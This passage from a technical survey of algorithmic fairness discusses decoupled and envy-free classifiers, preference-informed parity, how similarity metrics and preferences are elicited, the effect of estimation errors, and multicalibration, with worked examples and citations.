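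- **Rationality:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀), so the group does at least as well as with the pooled classifier.
- **Envy-freeness:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′), so it does at least as well as with any other group's classifier.

If both hold, a group's members have no collective reason to hide their gender or ethnicity from the hospital, or to lie about it.

Ustun and colleagues give an example in which the same symptoms point toward a disease in group A and away from it in group B. Separate classifiers misclassify a third of each group. A single classifier trained on both groups learns A's pattern, because A has slightly more records, and misclassifies two thirds of B. Requiring that classifier to be equally accurate for both groups would remove the disparity, but the classifier would then misclassify half of each group.

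Training a separate classifier for each group is known as **decoupling**. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) had already shown how to add it to any learning algorithm, using data from other groups when one group had too little. Small groups can still end up worse off, because a classifier trained on few records is unreliable. Ustun and colleagues proved that the number of records sufficient to confirm that a group prefers its own classifier grows with the inverse square of the margin of preference, so confirming a margin of one percentage point takes 25 times as many records as confirming a margin of five.

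Their method therefore splits the population only where it helps. It starts with the pooled classifier and divides people by one attribute at a time, and might end with one classifier for young men, one for older men and one for all women. It then tests each candidate set on data held back from training, and discards the set if there is significant evidence that any group would prefer a different classifier. Young and older women count as separate groups in this test even when they share a classifier. Because the test requires significant evidence, it can easily miss a violation in a small group.

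On five datasets covering income, reoffending, sleep apnea and lung cancer, the best version of the method produced no detectable violations. Zafar and colleagues' method, with a classifier for every group, produced violations on four of the five. In the sleep apnea data, two classifiers shared among six groups raised one group's accuracy by 30.8 percentage points over the pooled classifier. The largest gain in the lung cancer data was 2.8 points.

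Hospitals often have to remove gender and race from the records they share. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* presents a method for data without these attributes. A small neural network sorts people into groups by their remaining features, and a separate classifier makes the decisions for each group. The method trains the network and classifiers together to widen the margins in the two conditions above, with a penalty for putting nearly everyone in one group. With two groups, it was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a pooled classifier on five datasets. On German credit data, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for the pooled classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women.

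The method also had no violations on the three datasets where the paper compares it with Ustun and colleagues' work. That result is weaker than it looks because it covers only the preferences of the two groups that the network itself formed. Women or Black defendants might still do better with a different classifier. Having two groups also leaves only four comparisons to pass, while Ustun and colleagues' best version had to pass more than a hundred on the income data. The paper leaves that version out of its comparison.

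### Group envy-freeness and equitability

*Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) identifies a loophole in criteria that compare classifiers. A bank could approve all men and refuse all women, yet satisfy preferred treatment, if its classifier for men recognized women by their other features and refused them too. Women would then gain nothing by applying as men.

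Asking how people would fare in a different group raises another difficulty. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) points out that the decision-maker may measure members of some groups more accurately than members of others. People might then prefer another group solely because of its measurement errors.

Hossain and colleagues avoid the loophole by comparing the decisions that people actually receive. **Group envy-freeness** holds for group G toward group G′ if

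average of u_i(π(i)) ≥ average of u_i(π(j))

where i ranges over G and j over G′. On average, members of G must value their own allocations at least as much as those of G′. An auditor can check this without seeing the classifier, provided that the auditor knows the decisions and the utilities. **Group equitability** requires the two groups to have the same average utility from their own allocations. If all women want A, all men want B and everyone gets B, neither group envies the other, but the policy is not equitable.

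When everyone values a loan at 1 and a refusal at 0, both criteria reduce to statistical parity (for envy-freeness, if neither group envies the other). Like individual envy-freeness, they then don't depend on who is likely to repay. A designer can restrict the comparison to people who would repay, if the data identify them.

The criteria also require knowledge of people's preferences. Without it, the only way to guarantee that G won't envy G′ is to give every member of G the same lottery, equal to the average allocation in G′. Any other way of repairing a finished system to meet this standard requires learning what people want.

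In simulated advertising with five advertisements and four groups, Hossain and colleagues cut group envy by about half or more by penalizing it during training. Penalizing individual envy gave similar results but took so much longer that they left it out of their larger tests.

### Preference-informed statistical parity

Kim and colleagues also adapted their approach to groups. Let S be a protected group and T everyone else, and let each person receive one of two decisions. A policy satisfies **preference-informed statistical parity** (PISP) if there is an alternative policy such that

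1. everyone in T receives the same decision as under the real policy,
2. the alternative satisfies statistical parity between S and T, and
3. every member of S likes their real decision at least as well as their decision under the alternative.

Suppose a firm gives each of 20 trainees a full-time or part-time contract. Ten trainees belong to group S, where seven want full-time work and three want part-time work. The other ten belong to group T and all want full-time work. If everyone gets the contract they want, 70% of S and 100% of T work full-time, so the policy violates parity and even the four-fifths rule. It satisfies PISP, because giving all of S full-time contracts would achieve parity without making any member of S better off. Seven would have the same contract as before, and the other three prefer part-time work.

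For other policies, let k be the number of people in T with full-time contracts. The alternative must then give exactly k members of S full-time contracts. It can give either contract to members who already have the one they want, but everyone else must keep their current contract, or they would prefer the alternative. The policy therefore passes exactly when

- at most 10 − k members of S work part-time against their wishes, and
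- at most k members of S work full-time against their wishes.

With k = 10, the firm violates PISP if it refuses a full-time contract to even one of the seven who want one. With k = 6, it may refuse four of them, so only three of the seven (43%) get the full-time work they want, compared with six of ten (60%) in T. This weakness comes from parity, which would let the firm give three of S's six full-time contracts to the people who don't want them.

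PISP also protects only S. If everyone in S gets what they want, the firm passes even when it refuses full-time work to everyone in T. A designer who wants to protect both groups has to run the test a second time with S and T swapped.

### When a minority inside the group loses

The same firm illustrates what happens to people whose wishes differ from their group's. The table shows only whether S has grounds for complaint. For preferred treatment, a full-time contract counts as the beneficial decision. T's classifier is assumed to give S the same contracts it gives T. For group envy-freeness, the contract a person wants is worth 1 and the other 0.

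| Policy | Statistical parity | Preferred treatment | Group envy-freeness | PISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the contract they want | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone works full-time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| S works full-time, T part-time | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The policy that everyone likes best fails preferred treatment, because it gives S seven full-time contracts, while T's classifier would have given S ten. Both policies that force three people into full-time work meet the criterion.

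The last policy satisfies group envy-freeness because S values its own contracts at 0.7 on average and T's at 0.3. Three members of S envy everyone in T, but the other seven outweigh them in the average. PISP rules out this policy because it is based on each member's own preferences. Like parity, though, PISP still allows the firm to put everyone on full-time contracts.

Criteria based on accuracy have the same problem. Suppose a pooled classifier misdiagnoses 20 of a group's 100 patients and the group's own classifier misdiagnoses 15. The group's own classifier may have corrected all 20 errors and made 15 new ones. Ustun and colleagues say their conditions ensure that a majority of each group prefers its own classifier, but in this example the 20 patients who benefit are a majority only of the 35 whose diagnosis changes.

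*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* shows how large such a minority can be. With two groups, about 9% of people in the income data and 13% in the rearrest data got a wrong decision when another available classifier would have been right about them.

Smaller groups help to some extent. When Ustun and colleagues used Zafar and colleagues' method to split the income data by gender alone, they found violations among the 12 groups defined by gender, immigrant status and marital status. But smaller groups have fewer records, and people with unusual wishes may not share any recorded attribute.

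Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that some individuals may dislike what their group prefers. They suggest requiring every member to prefer the group's classifier, but leave this to future work. Such a rule would remove much of the reason for having separate classifiers. Suppose a woman and a man both want a loan and are identical apart from gender. She accepts the women's classifier only if it approves her whenever the men's would, and the same condition applies to him with the classifiers swapped. The two classifiers must therefore agree about them, and about everyone else who has a counterpart in the other group.

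Kim and colleagues concede that group criteria protect only the average member and can permit blatant unfairness to individuals or large subgroups. They say these criteria are popular because they are simple, are easier to enforce, and need no similarity metric. Those are good reasons for an auditor with limited data to use them, but they don't help the three trainees.

The choice therefore depends on how much people within a group differ in what they want. Nearly all patients want an accurate diagnosis, so Ustun and colleagues' conditions suit medicine, where using gender or ethnicity is often acceptable. Ustun and colleagues consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing, where separate rules for each group may be wrongful discrimination. When members of a protected group want different jobs or contracts, PISP is the better choice, but the designer must find out what each member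 wants.

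## Obtaining the similarity metric and the preferences

PIIF requires a distance between every pair of people and a utility for each person under each outcome. For 1,000 people and 10 outcomes, that is 499,500 distances and 10,000 utilities, and most organizations have collected neither.

Setting the distance between two people too large permits treatment that PIIF should forbid, while setting it too small makes the test stricter than it needs to be. An error in a utility can have either effect, depending on which outcome it concerns.

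### Existing scores and regulators

The cheapest metric comes from a score that already exists. Kim and colleagues mention credit scores and insurance risk scores, and add that an outside regulator could specify a metric. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, a lender can set

d(i, j) = |s_i − s_j| / 550

so that applicants with scores of 700 and 645 are 0.1 apart. Nobody has to answer any questions. But the formula assumes that 55 points mean the same everywhere on the scale and that nothing outside the score matters. A regulator could correct for both, but it would need some way of finding the right distances.

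### Questions to an expert

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes getting the distances from a fair-minded expert who knows the field. The expert doesn't have to explain the metric, only to answer questions about particular people. "Is a more like b or like c?" is fairly easy. "How far apart are a and b, from 0 to 1?" is hard, because few people are used to giving such numbers and keeping them consistent. Ilvento's procedure therefore relies mostly on the easy question:

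1. Pick one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using the easy question. Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.
3. Ask for the numeric distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen margin α, split the list in half and repeat the step on each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the first person's distance.
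4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, the third step takes at most about 250 numeric answers. Apart from a rounding error of up to α, the estimates never exceed the true distances, because the distance between x and y is at least the difference between their distances from r. A policy that satisfies individual fairness under these smaller distances also satisfies it under the true ones. The same is true of PIIF, because smaller distances leave fewer alternatives to serve as the benchmark.

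Underestimates can still cause problems. Suppose r is an average student, and both i, who has excellent grades, and l, who has poor ones, are at distance 0.4 from r. The estimated distance between i and l is then 0, although the true distance could be as high as 0.8. The university would have to give l an interview that l likes as much as i's. Choosing the strongest student as the reference point would avoid this mistake. When people differ in more than one respect, no single reference point is enough, so Ilvento uses several and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. The estimate for a pair falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from either member to a reference person, so randomly chosen reference people work well if most of the population is close to at least one of them.

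Ilvento's main results assume perfectly consistent answers from a single expert, or from several who always agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the expert say that a comparison is too close to call.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numeric question altogether and allow wrong answers to the easy one. In exchange, they assume that the metric has a particular form, the **Mahalanobis distance**:

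d(i, j) = √((x_i − x_j)ᵀ K (x_i − x_j))

Here x_i lists person i's features, and the matrix K determines how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. They also assume that an expert who has to say whether i is closer to j or to k will choose k with probability

exp(d(i, j)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²))

This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons. The expert correctly chooses k 62% of the time if the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 0.5, and 92% of the time if they are 3 and 0.5. The algorithm roughly estimates K from all the answers, then adjusts it in small steps to make those answers as probable as possible.

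In a test with 120 artificial people, Olson and colleagues used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers. At five seconds each, an expert would need almost 1,200 hours. Olson and colleagues also trained a classifier to be fair under the learned metric on two artificial datasets and three real ones, and its score on a measure of individual fairness differed by less than 1% when they switched to the true metric. But they generated the true metric and the expert's answers by computer in every test, including those with real people's records. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not whether experts' judgments have that form.

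In this model, an expert who makes fewer mistakes appears to have a metric with larger distances, so PIIF would permit larger differences in treatment. Someone still has to decide how much difference in treatment a given learned distance justifies.

### Judgments from many people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, don't try to learn a metric. They start from the observation that people often recognize unfair treatment without being able to define it. After an umpire penalized Serena Williams at the 2018 U.S. Open, for instance, the tennis player James Blake objected that he had said worse and gone unpunished. So they show participants two people, A and B, and offer four answers:

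- A and B should get the same treatment.
- A should do at least as well as B.
- B should do at least as well as A.
- The system may treat them differently.

An algorithm then finds the most accurate classifier that keeps violations of these judgments below a set limit, giving more weight to judgments that more participants share.

They tried this with 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 pairs of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset that records whether police arrested each defendant again. The students' views of what was fair varied greatly, as did the accuracy the system would lose by following each student's answers. A small fraction of the judgments caused most of the conflict with accuracy.

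*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) similarly collects judgments about which people are equally deserving, then transforms the data so that those people end up close together. Since nobody can judge every pair, *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extend known similarities to other pairs in a network.

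Only some of these answers are useful for PIIF. "A should do at least as well as B" makes sense for a loan, but not when A and B want different jobs. But a designer can set the distance to 0 for each pair that should get the same treatment and to 1 for all other pairs.

Judges may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Individual fairness would still require A and C to have the same lottery, because each must have the same lottery as B. PIIF does not require this when tastes differ, because A may not want B's outcome and B may not want C's, even if A envies C. The designer can therefore use the judgments as they are.

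### Feedback on violations

A system can also learn from its mistakes while making decisions. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) assume an auditor who reviews each round's decisions and points out people whom the system has treated too differently, without giving a number. If the complaints exactly fit some Mahalanobis distance, their algorithm makes a limited number of unfair decisions, and its average performance approaches that of the best fair policy. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) extends the approach to auditors whose complaints follow no known metric.

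Learning from actual decisions takes less of the auditor's time than asking questions in advance, but real people suffer the unfair decisions the system learns from. That may be tolerable for advertisements, but less so for medical residencies. A designer willing to protect people only on average can instead work from a small random sample of distances.

### Objections to the metric

Jung and colleagues' students disagreed, and satisfying everyone can require much larger changes to decisions than satisfying one group. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates how much larger. Suppose that four applicants have approval chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel of judges wants the first two to differ by at most 1/6, and likewise the last two. Another panel wants only the middle two to be that close. The lender can satisfy either panel by changing each chance by at most 1/12. To satisfy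 both, it must change some chances by 1/4, three times as much. With n applicants, this factor can be as high as n − 1.

A designer might instead use the median of the judges' distances, which restricts decisions less but ignores any judge who sees two people as much more alike than the others do. The choice is partly political, so better statistics won't settle it.

Will Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects to the whole approach, partly because he worries that people's implicit biases will affect the metric. Ilvento's expert is free of explicit bias, but implicit bias could still affect the answers. An expert who has mostly worked with graduates of one university may place them far from equally good graduates of another, and at a distance of 1, PIIF puts no limit on how the system treats the second group. Publishing the metric helps because outsiders can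 look for pairs with the same qualifications and a large distance, but it helps much less if the outsiders have the same bias.

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. Jung and colleagues recount a story that illustrates the problem. After the Columbia University protests of the 1960s, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Whether we call this treatment unfair or, like Morgenbesser, only unjust, a similarity rule doesn't prevent it, though a welfare floor might.

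Fleisher also objects that a metric depends on prior moral judgments. Someone has to decide whether a career break counts before anyone can say how similar two engineers are. Ilvento's partial answer is that people can often identify unfairness in particular cases without a theory of it. A metric can then extend a few thousand such judgments to half a million pairs. But the metric can't show that those judgments were wrong, so Fleisher is right that it doesn't define fairness.

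Finally, Fleisher argues that some values have no common scale. If one applicant has better grades and another learned to program while caring for a sick parent, there may be no correct number for the distance between them. Jung and colleagues' fourth answer lets judges leave such a pair unconstrained, but then neither applicant has any protection relative to the other. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should be one tool among several, and that seems right for PIIF too.

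Others worry that a metric for individuals will conflict with fairness between groups. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns (2020) argues that the principles behind the two are compatible and that the conflict comes from applying the measures without asking what causes the unfairness in a given setting.

Suppose that students at a poorly funded school have grades 0.4 points lower than students at a rich one. If the university thinks the funding explains the gap and that students shouldn't be disadvantaged by it, it can add 0.4 to the first group's grades before computing distances. If the two groups' grades then have the same distribution, individual fairness also guarantees statistical parity, by the theorem of Dwork and colleagues. If the university thinks the gap reflects differences for which students are responsible, it has no reason to demand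 parity. The conflict appears only if the university uses unadjusted grades for the individual test and demands parity for the group test, because it then holds students responsible for the gap in the first test but not in the second.

Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from what lawyers call individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own facts. A metric applies one general rule to everyone, so a person with unusual circumstances can have a legitimate complaint even if the system has followed the metric perfectly.

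### Finding out what people want

Preferences are easier to obtain than distances because each person is an authority on their own. The main sources differ in how much they ask of people and what they reveal:

| Source | What people must do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Put the outcomes in order | The order only |
| Ratings | Give each outcome a number | The order and a rough idea of strength |
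| Repeated choices | Answer many questions about pairs of outcomes | The order and strength, if the answers fit a statistical model |
| Clicks | Nothing extra | How they reacted to what they happened to see |

Calculating expected utility requires knowing how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking of X over Y over Z doesn't show. To measure this, one could ask, "Would you rather have Y for certain, or X with probability q and Z otherwise?" Someone who finds the two options equally good at q = 0.9 values Y at 0.9, on a scale where X is worth 1 and Z is worth 0. With 10 outcomes, eight such answers per person are enough, but few people could give them accurately.

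Repeated choices avoid asking for numbers. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, use the question "which item do you like more, k or ℓ?" and assume that people choose k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(v_k − v_ℓ)))

Someone who picks k over ℓ 73% of the time then values k at 1 more than ℓ. We can learn only the differences between values from such answers, not their overall level. This doesn't matter for PIIF because the probabilities in any lottery add up to 1, so adding a constant to all of someone's utilities shifts both sides of the test equally.

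Stochastic domination requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Lottery p dominates lottery q if it gives at least as high a chance of a first choice, of a first or second choice, and so on. Everyone with that ranking then has at least as high an expected utility from p, however strong or weak their preferences. But for many pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed second choice and an even chance of a first or third choice, neither dominates the other. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) therefore distinguishes a strict form of envy-freeness, in which each person's lottery must dominate everyone else's, from a weak form, in which nobody else's lottery may dominate theirs.

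PIIF with rankings follows the strict approach, since i's lottery must dominate some permitted alternative. Under total variation distance, this test is simple. Moving probability d(i, j) from i's favorite outcomes in j's lottery to i's least favorite lowers i's chance of a first choice, of a first or second choice, and so on, all as far as possible at once. Person i therefore passes against j exactly when, for every r smaller than the number of outcomes,

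i's chance of one of i's top r choices ≥ j's chance of one of i's top r choices − d(i, j)

For example, suppose i ranks X, Y and Z in that order, j has a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of Y, and the distance between i and j is 0.2. Then i passes with a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance of Y, but fails with a 25% chance of X, even if the outcome is otherwise always Y.

Anyone who passes this test would also pass with any utilities that fit their ranking. A failure may mean only that the ranking contains too little information. An organization could therefore collect rankings from everyone and ask for ratings only from those who fail.

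### When behavior misreports preference

Nobody can rank the thousands of jobs on a website, so companies infer preferences from behavior. *Whose?*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the main difficulty the **inversion problem**. Behavior depends on people's circumstances as well as on what they think or want, and circumstances differ between groups. In the chapter's example, a senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews of other people's papers, while a postdoc who writes at midnight after a long day produces 400-word reviews. A system that treats length as a sign of thoroughness will misjudge the postdoc.

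Clicks on job advertisements have the same problem. A person may skip a posting because they are in a hurry, because it appeared at the bottom of the page, or because past discrimination has led them not to expect an interview. People also can't click on postings they were never shown, so a site that has shown women few engineering jobs has little evidence about how many women want one. Showing postings at random would fill this gap, and some auditors learn preferences this way, but it means showing some people jobs they don't want.

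Even when behavior is a good guide, a minority's preferences may be harder to estimate, which Kim and colleagues warn could introduce new bias. A minority supplies less data, and a model trained on everyone mostly learns the majority's tastes. *Whose?* describes how the gap can grow. People who get poor recommendations use the system less, so they supply even less data, and their recommendations get worse. Methods that choose the most informative questions can widen the gap if they direct most questions to large groups with complicated tastes. The chapter recommends setting a minimum number of questions for each group, although this is somewhat less efficient.

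### How much errors in preferences can matter

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the designer's estimate û_i(c) of person i's utility for outcome c is within η of the true value u_i(c). The expected utility of a lottery is an average of these values, so its estimate is also within η of the true value. Let the true threshold T be the lowest true utility that i gets from any alternative PIIF permits.

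If the policy passes on the estimates, some permitted alternative p satisfies û_i(π(i)) ≥ û_i(p). Then

u_i(π(i)) ≥ û_i(π(i)) − η ≥ û_i(p) − η ≥ u_i(p) − 2η ≥ T − 2η

The first and third steps use the accuracy of the estimates. The second holds because the person passes the test when it is run on the estimates, and the last holds because no permitted alternative is worth less than T. A person who passes the test on the estimates can therefore fall short of the true threshold by at most 2η.

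Now suppose η is 0.02 for the majority and 0.15 for a minority. Person i gets Y for certain, while person j, at distance 0 from i, gets X for certain. The designer estimates that i values X and Y at 0.70 each, so i passes.

| | If i is in the majority | If i is in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible true value of Y | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Highest possible true value of X | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Largest possible shortfall | 0.04 | 0.30 |

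Both people pass the same test, but the minority member could be losing almost a third of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. An auditor who uses the same estimates as the designer won't notice this loss. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so one would expect an error about 7.5 times as large from a group with 1/56 as many answers.

Errors in the metric add to the shortfall. If the estimated distance between i and j is too large by α, the threshold falls by at most α, so the total shortfall can reach α + 2η. With α = 0.05, this bound is 0.09 for the majority member and 0.35 for the minority member.

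The designer could protect people by requiring each person's estimated utility to exceed the estimated threshold by 2η. For the minority this margin is 0.30, which is often impossible to achieve. If i and j are at distance 0 and have the same lottery, i's utility equals the threshold, so there is no margin even though i has nothing to complain about.

A more precise version of the bound suggests a better remedy. Errors matter only for the probability that differs between i's lottery and the alternative p, because the rest cancels out. The shortfall is therefore at most

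2η · D(π(i), p)

If i's own lottery is close enough to j's to satisfy individual fairness, it can serve as the alternative, and the shortfall is 0 however bad the estimates are. So the designer can stay near individual fairness for people whose preferences are uncertain, and depart from it only where the evidence is good. But this gives the minority less of the benefit PIIF was meant to provide, at least until someone collects better data. Asking people to confirm that they prefer what the system proposes would often be enough.

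### Dividing goods with poor data

Economists and computer scientists have found similar limits for dividing goods that can't be split. Dang and colleagues study m items and n people, with estimates of each person's value for each item that are off by at most ε. In the **Round-Robin** procedure, people take turns receiving the remaining item they seem to value most. If no item is worth more than b to anyone, nobody envies another person by more than

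2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. With 20 items, five people and values between 0 and 1, the first term is 0.16 if ε is 0.02 and 1.2 if ε is 0.15. In the second case, the errors alone could cause more envy than the most valuable item is worth. Dang and colleagues proved that no procedure without randomness can guarantee envy below 2εm/n, so a cleverer procedure wouldn't help much.

These are worst cases. If people's values and the errors are random, and there are many more items than people, giving each item to whoever seems to value it most will probably leave nobody envious. However, this result assumes the errors follow the same distribution for everyone, so it does not cover a minority whose preferences the system estimates less accurately.

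Dang and colleagues also combine Round-Robin with repeated choices. If each person answers four times as many questions about every pair of items, the guaranteed limit on envy falls by half. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, so asking about even half of them four times each takes 380 questions per person.

Liu, Kempe and Micha (2026), in *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback*, learn preferences from complaints alone, without asking questions. In their example, research groups share a laboratory, and each week an algorithm proposes a schedule. If the schedule is unfair, the algorithm learns of one group that would still envy another group's time slots no matter which one was removed. It keeps track of all the preferences that fit the complaints so far, and each new complaint rules some out.

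When a group's value for a schedule is the sum of its values for the slots, the number of weeks this takes grows polynomially with the number of groups and slots. If the algorithm learns only that someone is unhappy, the number of weeks can grow exponentially with the number of groups, so a complaint form should record who envies whom.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm stops when there are no more complaints. They consider it reasonable to keep a schedule nobody objects to, even if it's unfair. But a new group that doesn't know how to complain, or is afraid to, could be given the late-night slots for years.

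## What multicalibration can check, and what it cannot

Decision systems usually rely on predictions, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan or a visitor will click an advertisement. When a system predicts less accurately for a minority, people in that minority can get worse outcomes even if the policy using the predictions is sensible. **Multicalibration** is a method for finding and correcting such errors in thousands of groups at once. It can make predictions of a chosen event more trustworthy, but it cannot check whether people want the resulting decisions.

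### Calibration, group by group

One applicant's outcome can't show whether a predicted 70% chance of repayment was right, because the applicant either repays or doesn't. But among all applicants with a prediction of 70%, about 70% should repay. A predictor that meets this condition at every predicted value is **calibrated**.

Let x_i be the predicted probability for person i, and p_i the true probability given all the available information. The predictor is calibrated on a group S, to within a tolerance α, if for every predicted value v

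|v − average of p_i| ≤ α

where the average covers the members of S whose prediction is v. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, allow exceptions for up to a share α of the group, because too few people may receive some values for anyone to check them.

Calibration requires more than a correct average prediction. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of repaying, a lender could predict 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The average prediction would be correct, but the lender would be treating people with the same chance of repaying differently. Calibration forbids this, because only half of those given a 100% prediction would repay.

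However, calibration permits the opposite mistake. Suppose half of a group will certainly repay and the other half won't. A lender that predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone is calibrated on the group, yet it treats the reliable half as bad risks. A lender might do this if it expects little profit from a poor neighborhood and doesn't bother to study the people there.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore start with a collection of groups and require calibration on each, a requirement called multicalibration. If the collection includes the reliable half, the lender has to predict a probability close to 100% for them.

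The collection can't include every possible group, because it would then include each person as a group of one, and the predictor would have to be perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can identify. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 438,480 groups defined by four of them, such as women under 30 who own a car and rent their home. The groups may overlap, and they don't have to involve gender, race or any other protected attribute.

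Unlike some other fairness tests, multicalibration doesn't require equal error rates. To explain why, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecaster gave A's dry days a much higher chance of rain than B's. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

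### Search, correct, repeat

The algorithm for producing a multicalibrated predictor is simple:

1. Predict 50% for everyone.
2. For each group in the collection and each narrow range of predictions, compare the average prediction with how often the event happened. Skip combinations that contain very few people.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that combination by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
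4. Return to step 2, and stop when a full search finds nothing to correct.

For example, suppose a job site predicts a 30% chance that each of 1,000 visitors will open a certain posting, and 300 of them do, so the predictions look accurate overall. But 200 of the visitors are women with engineering degrees, and 90 of them (45%) open it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm raises these women's predictions by 0.15, to 0.45. About 26% of the other 800 visitors open the posting, which is within 0.05 of the prediction, so the algorithm doesn't change theirs.

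The algorithm has to search again after a correction, because one correction can make another necessary. The 200 women now share a prediction with everyone who was already at 0.45, and that prediction may be off by more than the tolerance for some group within this combined set.

It nevertheless stops, because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall. Add up the squared differences between the two across all people. Shifting n people's predictions by their average error δ reduces this sum by nδ², which is 200 · 0.15² = 4.5 in the example. To see this, suppose that half of the 200 women really have a 60% chance of opening the posting and the other half have a 30% chance:

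- Before the correction, the sum for these women is 100 · 0.3² + 100 · 0² = 9.
- After it, the sum is 200 · 0.15² = 4.5.

The total falls even though 100 of the women lose a prediction that was exactly right. Later corrections will fix this if some group in the collection separates the two halves. Otherwise, those women keep the average as their prediction.

For N people, the sum starts at no more than N/4, since every initial prediction is off by at most 0.5, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose that the algorithm uses ranges of width λ, includes only groups with at least a share γ of the population, and skips any combination with less than a share αλ of its group. Each correction then involves at least αλγN people and an error of at least α, so there can be at most

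1 / (4α³λγ)

corrections. If all three numbers are 0.1, the limit is 25,000, however many groups there are. This calculation assumes that the algorithm can observe exact averages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues work with estimates, which changes the constant but not the argument.

With only a sample of outcomes, an algorithm that makes thousands of corrections may fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have it submit its average prediction for each combination of group and predicted value as a guess at the average outcome. If the guess is close, the algorithm learns only that; otherwise, it receives a slightly noisy estimate of that average. The number of records needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups only about doubles the number of records.

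The search itself is slower, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Faster methods exist for some collections of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a faster method for any collection would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe is hard.

They also proved that multicalibration can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy. For any set of existing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared error at most 6α higher than that of the best in the set. With limited data, though, correcting too many small deviations can make predictions worse. Ye and Li (2026) found in *Multicalibration Boosting* that stopping the corrections early is therefore important.

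The simulations also show why a designer shouldn't rely on overall accuracy alone. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, often predicted better overall than a simple linear model but could have a larger bias within groups defined by gender and ethnicity.

### Use and measurement

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups mattered, so this version needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It adds the model's current prediction to the list and trains small decision trees to predict the remaining errors. Each branch of a tree picks out a group and a range of predictions, much like the search above. The program stops when its predictions for people outside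 the training data no longer improve.

In live tests on 27 models, the new version significantly outperformed the old one on 24. On 11 public datasets, it reduced the error in the worst group by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the next-best method. These figures cover a huge number of automatically generated groups. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% and 51% respectively, so a designer who already knows which groups to protect gains much less by choosing the new version over the next-best method.

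Finding the worst group is hard because small groups often look bad by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's error by the error that chance would typically produce, and reports the largest ratio. If everyone's prediction is 50%, the typical chance error is 0.005 in a group of 10,000 people and 0.1 in a group of 25. An error of 0.05 is therefore 10 times the typical chance error in the large group, but only half of it in the small one.

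This avoids false alarms, but it gives priority to large groups. An error of 0.01 for the 10,000 people counts as 2, while an error of 0.15 for the 25 counts as 1.5. A company that always fixes the group with the highest number would start with the larger group, even though its error is trivial. A fairness auditor should also look at the unadjusted errors and collect more data on small groups whose errors seem large.

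*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies how much data is enough when there are too many groups to list and the algorithm can only call another program to find the group with the largest total error. Halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many records, down from about 128 times as many with the best earlier algorithms of this kind.

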